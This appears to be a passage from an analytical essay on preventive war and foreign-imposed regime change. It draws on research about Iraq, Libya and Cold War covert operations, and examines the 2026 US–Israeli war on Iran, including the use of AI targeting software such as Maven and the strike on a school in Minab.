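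Pauly distinguishes a state that wants disarmament but cannot make its promises believed from a state that wants the regime gone and has no promise to make. The first can improve its position by, for example, attaching separate sanctions to separate demands, so that each concession earns some relief, while the second has to change its aim. Pauly thinks the first description fits American policy on Iraq best from 1993 to 1998, and that the policy moved toward the second after that. In July 2002 Condoleezza Rice told a colleague who had come to discuss Iraq that the president had made up his mind. In March 2003 Bush said privately that "if Saddam Hussein leaves, we'll go in anyway".

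If Bush meant this, no inspection could have prevented the war, and Debs and Monteiro's model does not explain it. Some Iraqi officials had already reached that conclusion. In February 2003, one told Blix that the war was a "done deal" whatever either of them did. But Saddam had readmitted the inspectors in November 2002 and cooperated more as the invasion approached, which is odd if he was certain that it would not help. Pauly admits that his theory does not explain this cooperation. Perhaps Saddam still hoped to strengthen French and Russian opposition to the war, and since he had already disarmed, he had little to lose by letting the inspectors in.

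Pauly's distinction also fits Libya, where the United States made no progress on weapons while it wanted Gaddafi overthrown. Pauly finds that Gaddafi was ready to give up his nuclear programme before American soldiers caught Saddam. Gaddafi hesitated when he saw the capture on television, and went ahead only after another telephone call with the governments pressing him to disarm.

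## The record of regime change imposed from outside

In Debs and Monteiro's model, a dominant state that wins a preventive war keeps what it has won. In practice, it also has to deal with the defeated country's next government. After 2003, several political scientists assembled large sets of cases to find out how often governments installed from outside were democratic, peaceful or friendly to the state that had installed them.

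Al Majalla's *American-led regime change is usually disastrous* cites a count by the political scientist Alexander Downes, who found that one state forced out another's leader about 120 times between 1816 and 2011. The United States was responsible for nearly a third of these cases.

### Little gain in democracy

American leaders justified the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq partly as a way to spread democracy. Monten and Downes (2013), in *Forced to Be Free?*, tested that idea on seventy twentieth-century regime changes. In their summary for policymakers, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, they report that the targets gained little democracy on average compared with similar countries where no outsider had intervened, and were no more likely to become stable democracies. Democratic interveners did no better than authoritarian ones, and the United States did no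 better than other democracies.

Regime change worked worst when it removed a leader and left the rest of the political system alone. The Shah of Iran and Augusto Pinochet of Chile, who took power after American-backed coups in 1953 and 1973, ruled as dictators and resisted giving up office through elections. Rulers like these have little support of their own, so a fair vote threatens them.

Interveners who also built institutions, for example by sponsoring elections, seemed to do better. Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, notes that such efforts had a strong positive relationship with democracy across the full data set of 6,618 observations going back to 1816. But when Downes and Monten compared only similar countries, the relationship was weaker and significant only at the 10 percent level, a lenient standard. Peceny agrees that the stricter comparison deserves more weight. He also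 thinks institution-building might look better if the data included countries where outsiders pushed for a new political system without deposing the leader, as the United States did in El Salvador in the 1980s.

### Relations with the new government

A state pursuing offensive dominance may want a cooperative neighbour or ally more than a democratic one. Downes and O'Rourke (2016), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, found that regime change damages relations between the intervening state and its target more often than it improves them. They studied all the successful open regime changes of the past two hundred years and every covert American attempt during the Cold War.

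Downes and O'Rourke (2018) report in *The Trump administration wants regime change in Iran* that after one country overthrew another's government, the two were as likely to fight over the next ten years as pairs of countries with no regime change between them. This was true even when the intervener tried to promote democracy. When it installed a dictator, the two were more likely to fight.

Other research is more favourable. *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change*, by the political scientist Dan Reiter in E-International Relations, reports that imposing a new government after a war preserves peace between states more reliably than sending peacekeepers does. Reiter's examples are Afghanistan and Iraq, neither of which was going to attack its neighbours soon. Reiter compares ways of keeping the peace after a war, while Downes and O'Rourke ask whether the target becomes easier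 to get along with. These outcomes can differ, since a broken state may keep the peace because it is too weak to fight.

### American covert operations in the Cold War

*Covert Regime Change* (O'Rourke 2018) uses declassified documents to identify 64 covert and six open American attempts at regime change between 1947 and 1989. The American-backed side took power in 25 of the covert cases (39 per cent) and four of the open ones. Covert operations succeeded against 10 per cent of Soviet allies, 43 per cent of non-aligned states and 70 per cent of America's own allies, so they worked best against the governments the United States had least reason to fear. Some of the successes may have owed little to American support, since several of the parties it funded were already ahead in the polls.

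In *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), Ryan Grauer asked why a rational government would keep trying to overthrow Soviet-bloc regimes after its first eighteen attempts had all failed. O'Rourke's explanation is that secrecy lowers the cost of an attempt much more than it lowers the chance of success.

She then looked at what happened over the following ten years. A "military dispute" in the table includes threats and shows of force as well as fighting, and a "mass killing" means the state killed at least 1,000 non-combatants.

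| Within ten years | No American operation | Operation succeeded | Operation failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military dispute with the United States | 5.2% | 5.6% | 50% |
| Civil war | 19.9% | 37.5% | 41.2% |
| Mass killing by the government | 16.5% | 45.8% | 61.8% |

Failure hurt the United States because most operations did not stay secret. The surviving government knew who had tried to overthrow it, and afterwards it voted with the United States less often at the United Nations.

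### Did interveners choose troubled countries?

These figures do not prove that the operations caused the civil wars. Suppose that a third of the world's countries are unstable, and that 40 per cent of unstable countries and 10 per cent of stable ones have a civil war in any decade. The average across all countries is then 20 per cent. If the United States intervened only in unstable countries and its operations had no effect, 40 per cent of its targets would still have a civil war. These hypothetical results are almost identical to O'Rourke's actual figures.

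The usual remedy is matching, in which researchers compare each target with similar countries that experienced no intervention. O'Rourke paired every operation with two such countries. In her analysis of civil war, she matched countries on factors including wealth, population, ethnic division, terrain, political instability and past wars.

After matching, failed operations were still followed by significantly more disputes, civil wars and mass killings. For successful operations, the differences in all three could have been due to chance. An apparent loss of democracy after successful coups also disappeared after matching. O'Rourke calls her findings on the target states almost entirely negative, but her matched results support a narrower conclusion. Successful operations did not measurably improve relations with Washington, and failed ones made matters worse, but the evidence that successful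 operations caused civil wars is weak. With only 25 successes, though, a real effect would be hard to detect.

Matching can only adjust for measured differences. If the CIA acted because its officers saw a crisis coming, that crisis would not show up in data on income or mountainous terrain. Many failed operations also involved arming rebels, so in those countries the operation was itself part of the civil war.

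A ten-year window can also miss later failures. Jackson considers the 1953 coup in Iran arguably a success until the 1979 revolution brought a hostile government to power. That was 26 years after the coup, outside even O'Rourke's longest window of twenty years. Downes drew on the same history after American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. In comments republished by Defense Priorities, a Washington research group, he warned that an immediate success can turn into a long-term failure.

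A reply to Downes in Boston Review argued that a poor record is not enough to condemn regime change, because critics must also show that leaving the old government in place would have been better. Matched comparisons partly do this by showing how similar countries fared when outsiders left them alone. They are less useful for a regime whose conduct is too extreme to have a close match.

### Broken armies and divided loyalties

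In *Catastrophic Success*, Downes (2023) concluded that regime change makes both civil war and the violent removal of the new leader more likely. About a third of the regime changes he studied led to civil war within ten years. Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, an excerpt from an essay he wrote in 2011, put the share above 40 per cent. In some cases the civil war was part of the overthrow. After Romania invaded Hungary in 1919 and drove out its Communist government, the new ruler, Miklós Horthy, had roughly 5,000 supposed Communists and others killed.

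One of Downes's two main explanations for these failures is that an invasion can make the defeated army fall apart, leaving thousands of armed men with no pay and no place in the new order, as happened in Iraq. Reiter adds that war wrecks the roads, offices and factories that a new government needs to function. Reiter and Goran Peic found that regime change raised the risk of civil war more than eightfold when it followed a war between states, and had no such effect otherwise. Downes found a higher risk in both situations.

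The other explanation is that the new leader has to satisfy both the foreign government that installed him and the people he governs, and they usually want different things. If he obeys his patron, his people may rebel, and if he turns to them for support, his patron may remove him too.

Rwanda and Uganda helped Laurent Kabila take power in Congo in 1997, and many Congolese regarded him as a Rwandan puppet. In July 1998 he ordered Rwandan troops out of the country. Within days Rwanda was supporting a new rebellion against him, which grew into a war involving armies from across the region.

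O'Rourke traces the problem to the original dispute. The pressures that led a weak government to risk being overthrown rather than give in usually affect the next leader too. About half of the leaders whom the United States covertly installed later lost power through violence. The governments that replaced them were often more hostile to Washington than the ones it had overthrown.

Even free elections may not change the policies an intervener dislikes. Downes and O'Rourke cite a 2017 poll in which 81 per cent of Iranians called it very important for their country to develop its nuclear programme. An elected Iranian government would have had to take that into account.

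An intervening state can try to make up for the country's broken army by keeping its own troops there. They may suppress a rebellion, but they also make the new leader look more like a foreign puppet.

### West Germany, Japan, Panama and Grenada

Defenders of regime change usually begin with West Germany and Japan, which became stable democracies and American allies after 1945. Downes and Monten attribute this partly to the reforms that the United States carried out during its occupations, and partly to conditions that already existed. Both countries had industrial economies, little ethnic or linguistic division, and experience with competitive elections before their dictatorships. Their new leaders had their own reasons to fear the Soviet Union, so they seldom had to choose between satisfying the United States and satisfying their voters.

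Panama and Grenada had fewer of these advantages, but they were small. The United States tried covertly for two years to bring down Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, and then invaded in December 1989. It installed Guillermo Endara, who by most accounts had won the election that Noriega annulled that May. About 27,000 American troops took part, in a country of 2.4 million people. The same ratio of troops to people in Iraq would have required some 280,000.

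American forces landed in Grenada, an island of about 100,000 people, in October 1983, days after members of the ruling party murdered the prime minister. The German broadcaster DW reports that a British governor oversaw the transition after the troops withdrew, and that elections followed in 1984. Grenada had held elections until a coup in 1979.

In all four countries, the United States was helping to rebuild or restore something familiar. A dominant state that wants to overthrow a government rarely has the same opportunity. Downes and Monten note that poor and weak states are the easiest to defeat and the least likely to become democratic afterwards. O'Rourke adds that regime change is most likely to succeed where most of the population already wants what the intervener wants, but in such countries pressure short of overthrowing the government might be enough.

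### Libya in 2011

Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear and chemical programmes in 2003, when the United States and Britain made clear that they would leave him in power. They kept to this for seven years. The United States restored full diplomatic relations in 2006, and Gaddafi cooperated with it on security.

In February 2011, protests in eastern Libya became an armed revolt, and by mid-March Gaddafi's troops were approaching Benghazi, the rebels' main city. On 17 March the UN Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, but ruled out an occupation force. Ten members voted in favour, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. French, British and American forces started bombing two days later, and NATO took command at the end of the month.

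The resolution did not call for Gaddafi's removal. But in mid-April the American, British and French leaders wrote jointly that their task was not to remove him by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. The rebels had just rejected an African Union ceasefire plan because it would have let him stay. NATO kept bombing, and the rebels took Tripoli in August. On 20 October NATO aircraft hit a convoy in which Gaddafi was fleeing Sirte, and rebels caught and killed him.

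No NATO service member died in combat in Libya, but nobody took responsibility for keeping order afterwards. The country held elections in 2012, but the militias that had fought Gaddafi kept their weapons, and by 2014 two rival governments were at war. The first civil war had begun before NATO intervened, so the bombing alone did not cause Libya's breakdown. A victory for Gaddafi might also have been bloody.

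The Western governments had probably not planned to betray Gaddafi when they made the 2003 bargain. By 2011 a revolt had weakened him and made his removal popular, and he could not deter them. A ruler who expects to stay in office for decades must think about leaders who have not yet been elected. If each new American president has a 10 per cent chance of turning against him, the chance that five in a row will leave him alone is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59 per cent, even if each is sincere when taking office.

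It is less clear that keeping his weapons programmes would have saved Gaddafi. His nuclear programme had not got far by 2003, and he might not have built a bomb by 2011. He still had about half of his declared mustard gas, but it did not deter his opponents.

### What other governments said they learned

Within a week of the UN vote, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the United States had coaxed Libya into disarming with promises of security and better relations, and had then attacked it. In January 2016, after North Korea's fourth nuclear test, its state news agency said that Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi had both met their end after giving up their nuclear programmes.

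Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi in March 2011 for packing his nuclear equipment onto a ship and handing it to the West. Russia drew a lesson from Libya about UN mandates. When it vetoed a resolution on Syria that October, its ambassador said the Security Council could not consider Syria separately from what had happened in Libya.

These statements were also convenient for the governments that made them. North Korea tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, before the 2011 intervention in Libya, so the intervention cannot explain why it built them, though it is a good reason to keep them. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in 2015, four years after Khamenei's speech. Unlike Libya, which had surrendered everything, Iran kept thousands of centrifuges and could expand its programme again if the agreement failed. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from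 the agreement in 2018.

That same spring, Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed Libya's disarmament as the model for North Korea. North Korean officials objected angrily. Trump then described what had happened to Gaddafi as "total decimation" and said North Korea could expect the same if it refused a deal. Kim Jong Un, the North Korean leader, met Trump in June but kept his weapons.

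## The war on Iran, 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. President Donald Trump urged Iranians to take over their government. Nine months later the Islamic Republic was still in power under Khamenei's son, and Iran and the United States were still fighting over the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow sea passage out of the Persian Gulf. American forces had used AI to prepare strikes much faster than in earlier wars.

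### The strikes of June 2025

After Trump returned to office in 2025, he restored heavy sanctions on Iran and opened direct talks about its nuclear programme. Israel opposed the talks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* (2026). On 12 June the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, declared Iran in breach of its obligations for the first time in twenty years. Israel attacked the next day, hitting nuclear sites, missile factories, commanders and scientists. The United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Isfahan and Natanz on 21 June, and Trump announced a ceasefire two days later.

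Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, but the IAEA thought they had delayed it by only months. Before the attack, the agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That would have been enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran had enriched it further, to the level of about 90 per cent used in weapons. Iran then kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, so nobody outside the country could confirm where the uranium was.

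The strikes damaged Iran's equipment but made its programme harder to monitor. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a lower chance of detection makes both secret arming and preventive attack more tempting. The United States attacked again eight months later.

### What American intelligence said

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told senators that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not restarted the weapons programme he had suspended in 2003. That June, after Trump dismissed this assessment, she said that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks or months if it decided to. Her later statement was about what Iran was able to do, so it did not contradict her earlier one about what Iran had decided to do.

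In his State of the Union address in February 2026, Trump said that Iran had restarted its nuclear programme and was working on missiles that could reach the United States. The nuclear claim was hard to reconcile with his own statement that the programme had been obliterated. American intelligence had estimated that Iran would need until 2035 to build such missiles.

Iran was still a more serious nuclear case than Iraq had been in 2003. Iraq had no programme, whereas Iran had uranium close to weapons grade and long experience of enriching it. But the United States lacked evidence that Iran's leaders had decided to make a bomb.

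### From the protests to the attack

Economic hardship and the collapse of the currency set off huge protests in Iran in late December 2025. The government cut off the internet and killed more than six thousand protesters, according to estimates cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, with reports of over seventeen thousand more deaths under investigation. Trump threatened to intervene and then backed away from an immediate strike, but he assembled the largest American force in the region since 2003 while nuclear talks continued.

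Iran refused to end all uranium enrichment, and the United States and Israel attacked. Trump gave four war aims: to destroy Iran's ballistic missiles, eliminate its navy, keep it from ever getting a nuclear weapon, and end its support for allied armed groups abroad. He also told Iranians, "When we are finished, take over your government." Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, said the attack would create the conditions for them to do so. Jackson ranks stopping an Iranian bomb above the other objectives, but infers from the reporting that regime change was a core aim, particularly for Netanyahu.

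Iran's government could have met the demand on enrichment and stayed in office. But Israel had already attacked once during negotiations, and Trump had spoken favourably of regime change in June 2025, so Iran had little reason to believe that giving up enrichment would make it safe. The same problem of assurance had undermined American demands on Saddam Hussein.

### Forty days of bombing

The opening strikes killed Khamenei and many senior officials and commanders. On 8 March the Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that chooses the supreme leader, appointed Khamenei's son Mojtaba. The state had a legal procedure for replacing its ruler and used it while under attack.

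Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases in five Arab countries, and at airports and oil facilities in the Gulf. Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed movement in Lebanon, fired rockets at Israel, which responded by invading southern Lebanon. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping, which caused a worldwide fuel crisis. About a fifth of the world's oil and natural gas passes through the strait in peacetime, according to Arab News' *US reimposes its blockade on Iran after Tehran's attacks on ships* (2026).

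The United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire on 7 April. By then more than 13,000 targets had been hit, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, said the campaign had achieved its military objectives. Steven Cook, a Middle East specialist quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, pointed out that Iran's new leaders were no less radical than the old ones and that Iran had gained a hold over the strait that it lacked before the war.

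No complete count of the dead exists. The Human Rights Activists News Agency, an Iranian monitoring group based in the United States, had documented 1,701 civilian deaths in Iran by September. Estimates of all deaths there, including soldiers, range from about 3,400 to more than 7,600. Up to 3.2 million people fled their homes. Thirteen American service members had been killed.

### Truces, blockades and the Strait of Hormuz

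Talks in Pakistan failed in mid-April, and the United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports. Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely on 21 April. In June, Pakistan brokered an interim deal that gave the two governments sixty days to negotiate a full settlement and provided for the strait to reopen. Tankers were moving again when the United States lifted its blockade on 18 June, according to The Straits Times' *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain* (2026).

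The deal soon failed. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* reports that two weeks after the deal was announced, the United States accused Iran of drone attacks on two ships and retaliated. Negotiators still met in Qatar at the end of June, but the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after further attacks on shipping. A week later the United States restored the blockade. It then bombed bridges and power stations in southern Iran, and the Iranian government counted at least 46 dead and more than 400 wounded since the fighting resumed, according to Michigan Public's *The U.S. and Iran blow past red lines* (2026).

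The United States paused that campaign in late July. The interim deal expired in August with the talks deadlocked, as Pearls and Irritations' *Why the US-Iran ceasefire collapsed* describes. Each side accused the other of breaking it. The United States complained of attacks on merchant ships and delays in the nuclear talks, and Iran complained that Israel was still fighting in Lebanon and had not withdrawn.

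Limited fighting continued through the autumn. In September American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers after attempted missile attacks on a US warship, and the price of oil rose above $100 a barrel. By late November talks had stalled, though neither side had resumed the intense fighting of March, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Iran wanted everything in the June deal, including an end to sanctions and the blockade.

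On 4 December, Iran's top security official said the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. The American blockade had turned back at least 163 vessels. The US Navy had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf over several months and had just destroyed its second Iranian mine-laying drone in a week. Trump argued that he needed neither a deal nor more bombing because the blockade was choking Iran's economy. But he also said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes after forming a new government.

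Trump's stated aims can be compared with what had happened by then:

| Aim in February 2026 | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Destroy Iran's ballistic missiles | Iran fired ballistic missiles at an American base in Jordan in September |
| Eliminate its navy | Iran could still lay mines and attack tankers |
| Prevent a nuclear weapon | No known weapon, but no agreement on enrichment either |
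| End support for armed groups | The Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, had begun a new offensive and attacked Saudi Arabia |
| Let Iranians take over their government | The Islamic Republic remained in power |

The table understates the military damage, since Iran had far fewer ships, missiles and commanders than in February. But the only aim still fully met was that Iran have no nuclear weapon, and it had none before the war. The Pentagon put its own spending on the war at $48.3 billion by November, which excludes what everyone else paid in higher fuel prices.

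### Preemptive or preventive?

The American and Israeli governments called the February attack "pre-emptive" (Dawn, *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes*, 2026). That term usually requires an imminent enemy attack, and the public evidence does not show that Iran was about to attack. Iran was negotiating, and American intelligence thought its long-range missiles were years away. Iran did have missiles that could reach American bases, and Washington might have expected it to use them if Israel attacked alone, but a danger that depends on an ally striking first is a weak basis for claiming self-defence.

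A UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded within days that both the attack and Iran's retaliation across the region ran counter to the UN Charter (Le Poidevin, 2026, Reuters). The 2002 National Security Strategy had stretched the meaning of "preemption" in the same way.

"Preventive" fits better, although Iran had been getting weaker rather than stronger. Israel had badly damaged Hezbollah, and the friendly Assad government in Syria had fallen. The strikes of June 2025 and the winter's protests followed. Jackson finds that both Trump and Netanyahu thought these defeats had left the regime vulnerable.

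A rival's temporary weakness can still give an attacker a preventive motive. In Fearon's model, the motive depends on how much the attacker's odds of winning would fall if it waited, whether the rival is rising for the first time or recovering from a defeat. Iran would probably have rebuilt its missiles and air defences, and it might have enriched its hidden uranium further, so the attack on its weapons was preventive. The call for Iranians to overthrow their government went beyond prevention, and for that goal the regime's weakness looks more like an opportunity than a reason for fear.

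The June 2025 war also shows a limit of preventive strikes that leave the target's government and knowledge in place. If they set the target back only a few months, the attacker soon faces the same choice again. By December, Trump was talking about a third round.

### Offensive dominance with an ally

The war's aims meet Monteiro's definition of offensive dominance. Destroying Iran's missiles and navy would change the distribution of power, and a new government might change the country's alignment. Neither the United States nor Israel set out to change Iran's borders.

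It is harder to say whether the world was still unipolar in 2026. Brooks thought so in 2023, while Layne had already counted China as a great power in 2015. Monteiro's argument depends on whether another great power would protect the target. Iran sold most of its oil to China and had close ties with Russia, but neither fought for it. Only armed movements such as Hezbollah and the Houthis did. Iraq had also lacked a great power protector in 2003. This could mean that the United States was still the only great power, or that China was one and chose to stay out. Iran had no great power protecting it in either case, so a state may be able to pursue offensive dominance in a region even after the world has ceased to be unipolar.

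The theory explains less about Israel's role. Netanyahu lobbied Trump for a joint attack early in 2026, and Israeli intelligence reportedly had a strong influence on the decision. Monteiro attributes wars of this kind to the freedom of the strongest state, but Israel, a much smaller ally, had a more urgent interest in fighting than the United States and had already drawn it into the war of June 2025.

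Iran also did more damage than a minor power is supposed to be able to. It could not deter the attack, but it imposed costs on the whole world economy by closing the strait, and its government was still in place when the bombing stopped. The United States began the war trying to revise the status quo, but much of its effort since the bombing stopped has gone into trying to restore part of it, by escorting ships through a waterway that was open before the war.

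### What Maven did and what people did

The Maven Smart System is targeting software made by the American data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to automatically find objects in drone video and other images. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives the clearest public account of how people used the software in the war on Iran.

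In the decades before the war, analysts used satellite photographs and other intelligence to build a list of possible fixed targets, such as bases and factories. Central Command maintained the list, and military lawyers examined it. Reviewers were supposed to look at each site again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they saw anything odd, they could ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel.

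Maven combined satellite images, radar, informants' reports and other information in one program, where officers could plan a strike by clicking and dragging. The software could also suggest targets, help to rank them, and recommend weapons and fuel loads. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, scanned and summarised documents for Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior American officials, the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons for them. People still approved the strikes, and Albergotti found no sign that either the military or Palantir wanted to remove people from the process.

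AI's main effect was on speed. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, collects the commanders' claims in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Cooper said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. The head of Air Force special operations said warnings now reached aircrews in two or three seconds instead of twenty or thirty minutes, which made the crews safer.

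American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives a total of 13,000 after a month, while Brennan gives the same total for 38 days. Over either period, they struck well under half as many targets per day, on average, after the first day.

By July, Cooper had reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets in Iran was "mostly exhausted". American commanders had met the same problem in Korea and Afghanistan, when they were not using AI. Software can help an air force get through its list sooner, but when the list runs out the air force must still choose whether to stop, hit the same places again or accept new kinds of target. The July strikes on bridges and power stations may reflect that choice, though no official has said so.

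### The school in Minab

American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab on the first morning of the war, a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 children. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Other counts reach 175 or more.

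The school had once been part of an adjacent compound of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's main ideological military force, but by 2016 a wall separated the two and the school had its own entrances. Trump at first blamed Iran. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that nobody had discussed this target with their forces beforehand.

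Albergotti's sources blamed people rather than AI. They said analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school, which an internet search would have found, or failed to put it in the database. Albergotti argues that software was less likely than a person to make this mistake because it can compare far more images and documents.

Later reports support much of this. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting system had warned users to recheck old intelligence, and that officials had ignored the warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026). The Decoder describes a missed note that identified the building as a school, and a long delay in replacing an old target database. In September, officials described the strike to Bloomberg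 as a "cascade of preventable failures". They said Trump had asked for an overwhelming attack in the last days of February, which left less time to prepare the targets, and that cuts to civilian-protection staff and overreliance on AI had also contributed.

The cuts were deliberate. In 2022 the Pentagon began a programme to map where civilians were and study the risks to them before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

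According to Albergotti, language models such as Claude were still far from being able to make targeting decisions themselves. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, so outsiders could not check how much any of the software contributed to the mistake.

Asking only whether AI picked out the school may be too narrow. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI systems amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgements, whether or not AI created the faulty intelligence. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that these deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up that kind of error.

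At the same error rate, a campaign against more targets will hit more civilian buildings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one target in a thousand is really a civilian building. A campaign against 1,300 targets would hit about one, and a campaign against 13,000 would hit about thirteen. If the faster pace also halves the number of mistakes that reviewers catch, the second campaign would hit even more. AI could reduce the total if commanders used it to look for schools and hospitals on their target lists, but Lewis says armed forces rarely ask for such tools.

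The people who ordered the strike are still responsible for it. In September the UN mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of an indiscriminate attack. According to Shalev, the mission had written to Washington three times without an answer. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity. Trump had said in June that "nobody did that on purpose", according to Dawn. That is probably true, but it does not answer the mission, which found that American forces had acted recklessly, not that they had meant to kill children.

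### Why the bombing did not bring down the government

Steven Feldstein, a former American official who studies technology and war, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". In his view, the targeting systems were meant to produce as many good targets as possible, and nobody was using them to assess whether hitting those targets would win the war.

That describes the outcome well, but it does not show that AI caused it. The war's aims, its planning and the lack of ground forces explain most of the outcome. Jackson cites critics who argue that neither government had a plan for installing new rulers after killing the old ones. He thinks the two leaders mistook military capability for the power to bring about political change, and hoped that killing the leadership would either produce a more moderate government or cripple the state. He finds the same mistakes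 in five earlier attempts at regime change, most of which took place long before anyone used AI to choose targets.

The means did not match the aim either, because nobody in Iran was in a position to take over the ministries. In Iraq an army had marched to the capital, and in Libya armed rebels had advanced with NATO air support. The Iranian protesters whom Trump addressed were mostly unarmed, and the government had killed thousands of them weeks before. In *Strategic Attack on Iran*, Schmitt (2026) judged that the campaign had shown airpower to be "both essential and insufficient".

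Without Maven, American forces would probably have struck fewer targets in March, and more slowly, and they might have lost more aircraft. But the Assembly of Experts would probably still have chosen a successor, and Iran would probably still have closed the strait. Targeting faster than Maven allowed probably would not have changed either result.

Feldstein's argument is more persuasive as a claim about how leaders judged progress. Thousands of destroyed targets are easy to count and announce, and the administration declared victory several times while the strait was still closed. But he is giving an informed opinion about what leaders believed, and no published document shows that the strike figures misled Trump or his advisers.

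### Venezuela, January 2026

On 3 January 2026, eight weeks before the attack on Iran, American forces raided Caracas and seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. They flew him to New York to face drug charges. The administration presented the raid as a law enforcement operation, but Trump said the United States would run Venezuela until it could arrange a transition, and he made clear he wanted access to its oil.

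Later reports said the military had used Claude in the operation, but its role is not public. Albergotti notes that the military's AI is designed mostly to find unknown or moving targets, such as a president who changes his location, rather than fixed sites that analysts have already identified. The operation may have been a more natural use of the AI than planning strikes on bases in Iran.

The raid achieved its immediate aim within hours, with no American deaths. It removed Maduro but left his government in place. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, kept most of his officials and cooperated with Washington on oil. In Iran, the United States and Israel also removed the leader and left the system standing, but his successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, kept fighting. AI-assisted intelligence may have helped to find Maduro, but it cannot explain why Rodríguez cooperated and Khamenei did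 not. The two had different interests, different armed forces behind them and very different means of hurting the United States.

### AI and the decision to go to war

There is no public evidence that AI affected the decision to attack Iran. Accounts of the decision mention Netanyahu's lobbying, Israeli intelligence, the failure of the nuclear talks and the belief that the regime was weak. None describes a model that advised Trump to attack or a software forecast that the Iranian government would fall.

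AI may have had an indirect effect. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, promised a new era of American dominance through an "AI-first" strategy, so the administration expected a great deal from these systems before the war began. If Bloomberg's sources are right that Trump asked for an overwhelming attack at very short notice, slower methods of preparing targets might have forced him to wait or to accept a smaller attack. The systems would then have affected the size and timing of the attack rather than the choice to make it. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without any such system, when its leaders were at least as confident of an easy victory.

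## Would AI superiority tempt a leading state?

AI could change three things that a government weighs before a preventive war or forced regime change: how much it knows about the other state's weapons, how much it would lose by fighting, and how hard the defeated country would be to govern. Better knowledge should usually make war less likely, but smaller losses and easier occupation should make it more tempting.

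### Finding weapons programmes and hiding them

Software can compare far more documents and images than human analysts can. Inspectors used such comparisons in 2003 to answer the main nuclear charges against Iraq, and AI might have helped them clear Iraq of those charges much sooner.

But slow analysis was not the main problem. The CIA held to its theory about the tubes even though the government's centrifuge specialists disagreed. A program that summarised the 2002 intelligence reports would have repeated Curveball's fabrications.

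AI can also help a government to hide weapons. Drawing on work by Edward Geist, James Fearon argues that a state can make its nuclear weapons ever harder to find by adding decoys and other deceptions, probably with AI's help (chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND, 2025). The same methods should also help to hide secret laboratories and factories.

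An AI project is hard to assess from outside. Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that satellite images give a fair idea of a data centre's capacity but not of the algorithms running in it. Outsiders will know even less if developers keep their best models for internal use. Spies inside the project might be a better source.

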